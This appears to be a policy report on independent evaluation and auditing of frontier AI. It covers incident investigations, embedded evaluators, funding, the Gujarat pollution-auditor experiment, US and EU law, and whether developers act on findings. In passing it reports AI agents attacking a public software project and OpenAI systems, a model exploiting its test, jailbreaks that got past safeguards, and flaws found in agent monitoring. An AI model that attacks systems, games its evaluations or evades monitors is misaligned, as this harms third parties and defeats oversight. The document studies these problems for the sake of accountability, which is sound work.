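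One reader argued that nobody should call the work independent, because OpenAI could redact the report and deny METR access next time. The investigators partly answered the point about redaction in their opening statement, which beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces. They said that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They have no comparable answer about future access. The reader also thought the investigators had done a great job with what they had, and both judgements seem fair. The report is good evidence about one week and a few questions, within limits that OpenAI agreed to and could have refused.

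The events after that week have had no such review. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a blog post by the company noze that compares the two reports, describes a further attack on 19 July, this time on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's account is the only source for that attack. In a piece quoted by Common Dreams, the experts Arnold and Llerena argued that the country needs a federal body able to compel documents and testimony after serious AI incidents. They said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined this incident had done so with OpenAI's consent.

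In late July, before the August investigation began, METR called on companies to record such incidents and to have outsiders investigate the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted those investigations to find out how the agents' motives arose from their training. The August investigation covered what the agents did and the reasons they gave, but not their training.

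### Evaluators inside the company

The model behind most of the attack was not publicly available, so a test tied to public release might never have covered it. METR had argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before release because companies already use them internally. This is the main argument for embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with ongoing access to its models, records and staff.

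METR had already done something similar for short periods. In early 2026 one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR reported in October that one of its employees and a Redwood employee had later done the same at OpenAI, with similar results. Outsiders could not have found these flaws by questioning a public chatbot.

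On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed three steps: embedded outside evaluators, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first unilaterally. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and pledged to match the commitment on evaluators, according to the news agency ANI. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported for American public radio that both companies were expanding their work with outsiders by the end of the month, though questions remained about the quality of the science and the evaluators' independence.

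The White House followed on 29 September with a voluntary accord, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The external auditor need not have an embedded evaluator's continuing access, so a company could comply with much less than Amodei and Altman had promised. All six companies are American, and the accord does not open the Chinese developers of the leading open models to inspection.

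METR's published work at Anthropic and OpenAI since the pledges still consists of separate projects. Besides the test of OpenAI's monitoring, METR lists an assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October. It also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. Each project was substantial, but METR had a particular question to answer. An evaluator with continuing access could also follow up on things nobody had thought to ask about.

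METR has proposed three subjects for such work:

- what a developer's internal incidents show, and whether training might be hiding evidence of worse problems;
- whether the developer's own agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them;
- how much AI is speeding up the developer's progress.

All three apply to companies that publish their weights. Downloading a model doesn't show an outsider what its predecessors did inside the company or how the developer guards against its own agents.

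### Permission to test what is already public

Embedded evaluators will always be few, and most researchers can test models only through the public service. In 2024, hundreds of researchers asked for a safe harbour for good-faith testing. It would have to protect their accounts as well as shield them from lawsuits, because a company's automatic systems could shut down an account halfway through a study even if the company had promised not to sue.

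To a company, a researcher trying to extract weapon-making advice looks just like a criminal doing the same. The company could ask researchers to register first, but then it would learn who was testing its model and could choose whom to accept. An independent body such as a university could vouch for researchers instead. Companies might still want rules on handling dangerous results, and those rules could limit publication.

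A safe harbour also doesn't give evaluators more access than the public service allows. The guardrails stay on, and Charnock and colleagues note that limits on the number of queries may prevent statistically meaningful results. A developer can't excuse harm to third parties either. When the UK institute's test agents acted against a public software project in July, the injured parties were the project and its users, and a promise from the model's developer would not have bound them.

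Researchers who study open weights need such protection less, so they can publish unfavourable findings more easily. Anyone who compares the number of known flaws in open and closed models should allow for this difference.

### Secrets on both sides

Companies usually present secrecy as their own problem, but evaluators have secrets too. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the difficulty formally. Let $P_M$ be what the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator and $R_E$ what the evaluator needs from the owner. Let $P_E$ and $R_M$ be the same things with the roles reversed. There is a mutual privacy problem when both of these hold:

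$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \emptyset \quad \text{and} \quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \emptyset$$

The evaluator and the developer each need information that the other wants to hide. The evaluator may need to see the training data, which the developer may hide from competitors or copyright lawyers. The developer may want to see the test questions, perhaps to check that they are fair, while the evaluator wants to keep them out of the next model's training data. A developer that knows exactly how an evaluator will score a model can also build the model to do well on that measure without making it safer.

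Running a test on a closed model sends the questions through the developer's servers, where the developer could record them. Bucknall and colleagues say this is why the team behind ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, ran OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully secret set. An evaluator of an open model can avoid the problem by running the weights on a computer it controls, as the US institute did with DeepSeek. The best secret tests are therefore safer to use on open models, which gives those models one advantage in a common testing scheme.

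The evaluator also needs to know that the model it tested is the one the public gets. A developer has a motive to submit a cautious version for testing and sell a more useful one. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing else about it. This works only if someone checks that the developer attaches the identifiers honestly. When the weights are published, anyone can compare the files to see whether two versions are the same.

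Other remedies use hardware, such as a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer where an evaluator could test a model without either the evaluator or the developer seeing the other's material. Charnock and colleagues think such tools still need to become more efficient on large computations, and note that enclaves currently require all parties to be online at once. For now, evaluators mostly rely on their staff to keep information confidential. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

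Developers have some reason to worry about evaluators' security. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems methodically. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. An organisation that holds the secrets of several competing companies will probably attract more such attempts, and a small research group may find it hard to match the security of the companies it examines.

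### Time and the right to publish

The European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is enough time to run existing tests but rarely enough to design new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

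An invented example shows what the extra weeks can buy. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, and an evaluator can complete 100 independent runs a day. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in $n$ runs is

$$1 - 0.999^n$$

The chance is about 39% after five working days and about 86% after twenty. A faster evaluator could reach those odds sooner but would still need time to read the transcripts and notice what had happened. Developers fairly object that a model may change during a month of testing, so the evaluator ends up describing a version that nobody will use. Developers could address this objection by allowing a short second round on the final version.

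The extra weeks before release matter most for an open model because the developer can't withdraw the weights afterward, even though outsiders will then have unlimited time with it.

AI companies now have somewhat less control over what METR publishes about them. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and readers can't tell what METR might have written otherwise. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could still redact non-public information, but METR said publicly whether the redactions mattered. Anthropic has gone further, giving METR both the full and the redacted drafts of a risk report for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). An outsider with both drafts can judge whether the public version's omissions are misleading. METR (2026) again worked from an unredacted version when it reviewed the equivalent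 report on Claude Opus 4.6.

This remedy works only for material the company put in the draft. Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automating AI research relied heavily on evidence it summarised but did not publish, including a staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* tried to mark where its own conclusions depended on such evidence, but did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

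### When access does not produce evidence

Twelve days after Amodei's pledge, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asked how to ensure that the promised access would yield useful results. The distinction in its title is sound, because an evaluator may work inside a company and still lack the relevant data, or have the data and find that it settles little.

In its May review of the same February report, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion, although Anthropic had supplied non-public evidence and METR knew more from its other work with the company. METR thought the staff survey showed little about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, its wording and the breadth of its questions. Earlier METR research had also shown that people answer such questions unreliably. METR also thought the argument overlooked the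 possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it automated the work completely.

Anthropic needed a better way to measure whether AI was speeding up its work. A survey of its staff was a poor substitute, and letting more outsiders read the answers would not have fixed that. Later, in October, METR tried to answer the same question from outside by assessing AI's effect on research at Anthropic.

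The May review also shows that an unpaid partner with no legal powers can publish an unfavourable verdict on the company that gave it access and still keep working there. But Anthropic had invited the scrutiny, and METR said after its first such review, in 2025, that its practices would not be robust against a developer trying to game them. To guard against that, an evaluator would need to choose some of the records itself, talk to staff without a manager present and check the company's statements against its logs. An embedded evaluator could do all of this if its contract allowed it.

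## Who chooses and pays the auditor

METR takes no money from the developers it examines, but in most industries a company hires and pays its own auditor. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, someone other than the factory hired and paid the pollution auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the auditors then reported much more honestly and that the factories polluted less.

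### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to submit yearly environmental audits. Each plant in the study's category hired a private firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent its report to the plant and the state regulator.

The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify a firm that filed false reports. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Despite these formal safeguards, the plant was still the auditor's customer. Plants that disclosed their fees paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements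 they reported.

The researchers worked with the regulator on all 473 plants subject to these private audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 at random for a new system, which ran through 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
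- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' plant readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of these plants, without telling the auditors beforehand.

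Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in chimney gases. When colleges repeated the measurements, they found that only 41% did. The auditors placed 73% of their readings just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, but only 19% of the colleges' readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

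The new system reduced these false passes by about 80% but did not end misreporting. Auditors still reported 39% of particle readings as just under the limit, when the true share was 14%. Firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Nearly all the reduction was in water pollution, and most of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits, which probably explains why those plants cleaned up most. The average effect depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme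 1% of readings reduced it to 0.11 standard deviations.

Duflo and colleagues could not say which of the four changes mattered most, because they had introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised that part. They also thought some of the changes would not work on their own. For example, if a central fund pays the auditor but the plant still chooses who it is, auditors can still gain business by being lenient.

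### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warned that their results might not apply to other sectors, but the conflict of interest is the same in AI whenever a developer chooses its evaluator, pays it and decides whether to invite it back. The Gujarat results are also a reason to doubt that certificates and codes of conduct are enough, because auditors there could already lose their licences and could keep a client only for a limited time.

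In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms served hundreds of plants, so a firm could bear to lose one customer. But only a handful of companies build the most capable closed AI models, so an evaluator that offends one may lose a large part of its work. Random assignment also achieves less when only a few evaluators have the necessary skills and some of those have ties to the developer.

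Small numbers weaken random checks as well. If a checker repeats each audit with a probability of 20%, the chance that an auditor with $n$ clients escapes altogether is

$$0.8^n$$

If 20% of audits are chosen at random to be repeated, an auditor with 15 plants has about a 3.5% chance of having none of its audits repeated, compared with 64% for an AI evaluator with two clients. An AI scheme would therefore need to repeat most audits, perhaps all of them. That is possible with so few developers, though each repeat would cost much more than an air sample.

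A harder problem is deciding what counts as an accurate result. Gujarat's legal limit for particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and auditors and checkers used the same technique to measure them. AI has few agreed measurements like this. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed more than twentyfold, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model exploited the test. The difference between two honest evaluators' results could easily be larger than the distortion a dishonest evaluator would need to introduce. If evaluators' pay depended on agreeing with each other, they would have a reason to copy each other's methods, including the mistakes.

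For now, checking how evaluators work would be more sensible than paying them for a matching score. A second evaluator could rerun the same tests on the same version with the same computing budget, then read a sample of the transcripts to see whether the first report described them fairly. If the model's weights are open, the second evaluator could do this without the developer's permission and without warning the first evaluator.

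Truthful reports reduced pollution partly because the regulator could act on them. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants that took part in the audits. Most AI evaluations aren't backed by an authority with this kind of power, so better incentives for auditors might produce more honest reports without changing what developers do.

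### Where evaluators' money comes from

AI evaluators live on donations, contracts with developers, government money and investment, often in combination.

METR is the clearest case of an evaluator funded mainly by donations. It refuses gifts from frontier developers' staff and gifts made at their direction. Its supporters include foundations such as Pew and Packard, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK institute. It also has a small paid contract with the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

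This money has grown quickly. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to mid-August 2026, according to its *Updates*. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, which uses data from METR's tax return, lists $13.6 million received and $8.2 million spent in all of 2024. The return shows no income from selling services, which fits METR's account of its payment rule.

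The $71 million and the $13.6 million are not directly comparable, because donors may pay out a commitment over several years. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a single funding initiative that October, more than METR's recorded income for the whole year. Still, the new commitments would cover more than eight years of spending at the 2024 level. METR will probably spend the money faster, because it has to compete directly with AI companies for staff who understand the latest safety research, as its founder explained in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*.

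METR accepts free use of the companies' models, which is a payment in kind. A developer could make METR's research more expensive by withdrawing free access, but METR could still pay its staff. The developer therefore has less leverage over METR than a main customer has over its auditor, but more than a developer of open weights has over someone who has already downloaded them.

Foundations that fear an AI catastrophe fund much of this research, and a supporter of open models may suspect that an evaluator with such backers has a reason to keep finding dangers. Public donor lists help readers judge by showing when an evaluator depends on one donor, though they don't reduce that dependence. For example, Epoch AI's *Support us* lists every gift of $70,000 or more to Epoch AI, a research institute that runs AI benchmarks. The foundation Coefficient Giving gave the institute $22.7 million in October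 2026.

Developers pay some evaluators directly. If the fee does not depend on the result, as with the fee OpenAI offers, an evaluator cannot earn a higher fee by reporting a favorable result. But it may still expect more work from the developer if its report is favorable, and this same incentive corrupted the audits in Gujarat.

Public money pays for the British and American institutes, though the American one gets far less. In Europe, donors have begun to fill gaps in the regulator's capacity. Founders Pledge, which directs charitable gifts, says the European AI Office lacks the capacity to enforce its safety standards. It recommends $500,000 for FAR.AI, partly to build tests of manipulation for a group that works for that office, and $200,000 for Apart Research to run similar tests. This gives the regulator expertise quickly, but makes its ability to test depend partly on what interests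 private donors.

Some investors in commercial testing firms also develop AI. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025. Scale later worked with the US institute to develop a chemistry benchmark, which could be used to compare Meta's models with those of Meta's competitors. There is no evidence that Meta influenced the benchmark, but a rule that covers only fees from developers would not apply to ownership ties like this one.

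### Supervising the auditor or assigning one

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of large developers, prefers assessments that the developer commissions. The developer knows which parts of its system need examining, can check that an outsider will keep its secrets, and can schedule the work before a release. Buyers may also learn to ignore an evaluator that approves everything. But the plants in Gujarat commissioned their audits too, and their auditors competed on price and leniency until the regulator considered the reports useless.

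Brundage and colleagues would keep private auditors but supervise them more closely. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. At the second, auditors see more private information, take less on trust and examine the company as a whole. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

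They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. These levels would help readers avoid treating a week of tests as proof that a company is safe, but they do not determine who should pay. An auditor with excellent access can still soften its conclusions to keep a customer. Secure funding also doesn't guarantee that an auditor will see enough to conclude much.

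On independence, Brundage and colleagues want:

- public disclosure of financial ties between auditors and companies;
- standard contract terms that stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor;
- a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry, in either direction;
- urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

They also call for an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. Their model is the American board that Congress created in 2002 to oversee the accountants of public companies. That board decides who may audit, investigates misconduct and sets fines. An oversight board makes cheating riskier, but the customer still chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo and colleagues noted that Congress did not require companies to rotate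 auditors, although three former heads of the securities regulator had testified for it. In 2013 they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

Many contributors to the auditing proposal work for organisations that might do the audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions. They know the work well but would also benefit if audits became common. An oversight board should therefore include people who do not sell audits.

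The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) comes closest to the Gujarat experiment. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors against minimum standards and collect fees from AI companies that opt in. The clearinghouse would also assign an auditor to each audit, so a developer could no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work.

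Voluntary payment is a weakness because a company that expects a bad report has the least reason to join, unless customers or insurers insist. Even in Gujarat, where plants risked closure for not submitting an audit, about 30% of the plants in the new system failed to submit one each year. If only a few developers paid into the clearinghouse, it would depend on them almost as much as an auditor depends on the company that hires it.

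The clearinghouse would also be a government body. The memo argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so Congress should give agencies a role in overseeing private auditors who do the technical work. This would keep officials away from the test scores but would not stop an administration from pressuring the people who assign the auditors. The White House has already removed one director of the US institute within days.

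Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* would put an independent non-profit organisation in charge of a shared fund. With advice from companies and civil society, the organisation would approve assessment methods and set qualifications for assessors, such as experience in attacking models and strong security. Having an independent manager would ease the antitrust concerns that arise when competitors pool money. The fund would have to keep developers from shaping the approved methods through their advice, because they could still benefit from influencing the tests even if they couldn't choose their auditors.

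| Arrangement | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | Main check on the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned assessment | The developer | Usually the developer, sometimes donors | Its reputation |
| Supervised audits (Brundage and colleagues) | The developer, under standard terms | Still open | A board that can withdraw accreditation |
| Clearinghouse (Federation of American Scientists) | The clearinghouse | Companies that opt in | Accreditation and government oversight |
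| Gujarat's new system | The researchers, at random | A central fund | Surprise repeat measurements |

A shared fund or clearinghouse could also pay to test open-weight models. A company that gives a model away may earn little from it, and a foreign developer may refuse to cooperate, but the published weights could still be tested. Closed developers funding the tests might object to paying for examinations of their competitors' products, and open developers would ask who chose the models. Selecting models by a capability threshold announced in advance would answer both objections better than letting the funders make each choice.

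Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the best. The leading Chinese open models qualify, since the US institute put GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall. But the auditing plan covers only closed-weight developers, so a general scheme would need another way to deal with companies that publish their weights. Their models are easier to audit than their internal agents, security and decisions, which auditors can still examine only with the company's consent or a legal order.

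Insurers might eventually pay for some audits. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require explicit insurance for AI risks when they buy frontier systems. An insurer that has to pay for damage has better incentives than the developer, because it would rather have an accurate audit than a flattering one. But it would care mainly about losses it had agreed to cover. A developer that publishes free weights and sells no service might never buy a policy, and no insurer could cover the losses from the worst biological attack.

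### American bills and laws

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, send the report to the state's attorney general and publish a redacted copy. The developer would have chosen and paid the auditor, as in Gujarat before the experiment, but the public would have seen more of the results. The bill made no general exception for open weights, which was one reason supporters of open models opposed it.

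SB 53, the law California did pass in 2025, requires much less. Large developers of frontier models must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and state how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The strictest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so smaller developers are exempt from them whether their models are open or closed.

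Two other California bills from 2025 dealt with the auditors themselves. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. This protection would have given developers a strong reason to take part, but it would also have made a lenient certifier more valuable to them. If several approved bodies competed for customers, the attorney general would have had to catch the lenient ones, which Gujarat's regulator had failed to do. Open-weight developers would have faced a further difficulty, because a certificate for the original model is weak evidence about copies that other people have retrained.

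AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for people to report auditors' misconduct. A register makes it harder for a dishonest auditor to find new customers who don't know its record. The register would not have determined which companies need an audit, who assigns the auditor or who pays, so whether it affected an open or foreign developer would have depended on other laws that required audits.

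The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would set up licensed private bodies, called Independent Verification Organizations, to judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue for the bill by pointing to that summer's hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. They say the public learned of these incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. This overstates the OpenAI case, since they also report that Hugging Face's security team had noticed the attack, but it fits Anthropic's, which the company found months later when it searched its own records.

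Freedman and Hadfield want licensed verification to become a market with its own engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. They name METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, security companies and the large audit firms as organisations that already have much of the expertise. A market would probably increase the supply of evaluators faster than a government institute could. But Freedman and Hadfield do not discuss who would choose or pay each company's verifier, and a market alone does not settle those questions, since Gujarat also had a market of licensed auditors. They also do not discuss foreign developers or developers that publish their model weights. The bill's focus on a company's safety framework fits a closed developer best, because a verifier can check that OpenAI monitors its customers as promised, but no framework governs what people do with a model they have downloaded.

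Freedman heads Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, so the article is advocacy for a particular design. Supporters of the bill could strengthen their case by having the licensing body assign the verifiers and pay them from a levy on developers. The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker than a licensing law because the companies' promise of an external auditor is voluntary.

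### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) notes that the Act does not explicitly require anyone to audit those evaluations. Companies can sign the EU's code of practice to help show that they comply with the Act. The code goes further than the Act by directing developers of models with "systemic risk" to give outside evaluators free access.

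Under the code, a developer should also have qualified independent evaluators test such a model before release. The developer chooses the evaluators and would normally pay them. The code exempts the developer if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through this process, or if the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The second exemption could matter a good deal because evaluators are in short supply. The developer sends its full safety report to the European AI Office and publishes a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

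The Act also lets the European Commission test a general-purpose model, for example when a company's documents leave doubts about compliance. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company that refuses. The regulator rather than the developer picks and pays the evaluator, which removes the conflict of interest that Duflo and colleagues studied, provided the Commission has the staff and money to use the power.

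Developers who publish a model's weights and main technical information under an open licence are exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements. A licence that restricts who may use the model, as Llama 2's did, would not qualify. The exemption ends if the model poses systemic risk, and developers of open and closed models then have the same duty to evaluate them. Publishing the weights is one way to meet the code's requirement for free access.

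The rules apply to foreign companies that put a model on the European market, and the Act has no general exemption for small ones. Size matters indirectly, because the Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than $10^{25}$ calculations. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, the base of its R1 model, which gives

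$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

That is about a third of the threshold. An efficient open model can therefore be among the strongest in the world at release and still fall outside the presumption. The Commission can designate such a model on other grounds, including its capabilities and number of users, but somebody first has to test it or notice how widely it is used. Outside evaluators can test a model with open weights without waiting for the developer or the Commission.

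For AI in sensitive uses, such as lending and social benefits, the Act requires a separate "conformity assessment". Most providers of such systems can carry it out themselves, although Fortune describes it as external. Products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices, need an outside assessment. These duties now begin in December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They concern how a company uses AI in a particular product, so they would not produce a common test of open and closed models, even with an outside assessor.

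## What companies and governments did with the findings

A test reduces risk only if somebody acts on the result. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026, counts how often that happens. The first of its four authors, Stephen Casper, had previously argued for regulation, which is a reason to look closely at what they counted.

### From 1,120 findings to 25 responses

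The researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They listed 1,120 findings about frontier models and kept the 211 that were adverse, came from empirical work and concerned an identifiable model or developer. Each of the 211 also had to describe something that might be a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks, which are their public policies for managing severe risks. Of these findings, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.

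They then looked for a "specific and proportionate" response to each of the 179 findings. A response counted only if the company had taken a particular measure, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and had documented it publicly with explicit attribution. They found such a response for 25 findings and none for the other 154 (86.0%).

Governments did little better than companies. The researchers documented some use in policy for 40 of the 211 findings, about 19%, and only one case involved binding action.

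The 86% applies only to significant adverse findings, not to everything outsiders told companies. Identifying those findings also took judgement. The frameworks that helped define a hazard often describe risks in words like "severe" without defining how to measure them, so two careful readers could disagree about whether a given finding belonged among the 179.

### Fixes that outsiders can't see

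A company that repairs a flaw without announcing it counts as having done nothing. If $q$ is the share of the 154 findings that companies dealt with in this way, the true response rate is

$$\frac{25 + 154q}{179}$$

That gives 14% if companies made no private fixes and about 57% if they privately fixed half of the 154. The public record puts no upper limit on $q$. The Belfer Center paper accordingly concludes that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways outsiders can attribute and verify.

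The testing of OpenAI's GPT-5 suggests that private fixes are common. An article published by the Center for European Policy Analysis says that the UK institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model in 2025. The article gives no source for this. Its author, Marta Granados Hernández, held a fellowship at the centre named after Google.

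In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), OpenAI says it triaged more than a dozen reports from UK AISI, some of which led to product fixes and some to policy enforcement. The company does not say it fixed everything. Some reports may have needed no fix, for instance if two described the same weakness, but only OpenAI and UK AISI would know.

A safeguard test also can't establish the claim about biological weapons, because the forbidden answers may not be enough to make a weapon. In its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI treated the reasoning version as "High" capability in biology and chemistry but said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

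The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, reports in *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) that OpenAI gave outside assessors both early versions of GPT-5's reasoning model and the final candidates for launch. The assessors could therefore have checked the fixes by trying the same attack on both. But they worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish, so the public has only OpenAI's word that the GPT-5 fixes work.

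Even if OpenAI fixed every vulnerability the institute sent it, the 86% might not change. The researchers drew their 1,120 findings from published reports, which would not include vulnerabilities sent only to OpenAI. An evaluator who gets a quick repair in private has less reason to publish, while a university group with no contact at the company may have no other way to get its attention. Published findings could therefore have a lower response rate than findings in general.

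Companies sometimes describe a fix and credit the people who prompted it. CyberScoop reports that government testers found a jailbreak of Anthropic's safeguards that standard detection tools missed. The jailbreak was so serious that Anthropic rebuilt the whole safeguard architecture instead of patching it. Anthropic also said that giving government testers deeper access could lead to more sophisticated discoveries. A public statement like this carries little risk for a company once it has fixed the vulnerability, and it need not reveal the attack.

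The statement would be more convincing with test results from before and after the fix. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a paper from March 2025, found that government and independent evaluators mostly saw models with the safeguards already in place. It recommends publishing both sets of results, or sharing the details with a government institute if they are too sensitive to publish. With only the results from after the fix, a reader cannot tell whether the safeguard is strong or the model never had the ability.

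### Replies to a federal auditor

On the day the Belfer study appeared, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, released the results of covert tests it had run that spring on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Its investigators got past the safeguards of all four within 12 hours of testing each and obtained information that could help someone plan an attack, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). All four companies responded in writing.

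The companies' answers to GAO's findings show how hard it would be to score a company's response. Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, described improvements to their safeguards. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of the chatbot responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) notes that nobody had independently verified OpenAI's result. GAO withheld its methods and did not say which chatbot produced each result, so readers can't match a company's improvements to the weaknesses GAO found in its chatbot.

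Anthropic raised the marginal-risk objection, questioning whether the chatbots had given the investigators any advantage over an ordinary web search. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring a speed advantage was outside its scope.

One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether they did this for safety or by mistake.

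### Good and bad reasons for doing nothing

A company may have a good reason not to change a model. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told Huo that it was very difficult to ensure test results revealed much beyond the specific settings of the test. A developer that considers a finding an artefact of the set-up could be right, but it could also explain its decision publicly, as OpenAI did when it turned down some of the reviewers' recommendations on gpt-oss. The Belfer definition requires a mitigation, so an explained refusal appears to count the same as no response, and the figures would be more informative if they separated the two.

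Evaluators and developers also disagree about what the tests are for. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) treats outside assessment mainly as a way to confirm a developer's claims or add expertise. The British AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of the systems' safety. A report on a model's hacking ability can serve that purpose if it leads officials to strengthen a hospital network, even if the developer changes nothing.

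The policy figure is the better measure for such reports, but it also omits actions with no public record, such as those officials take after a confidential briefing. The count of 40 of 211 may therefore be too low.

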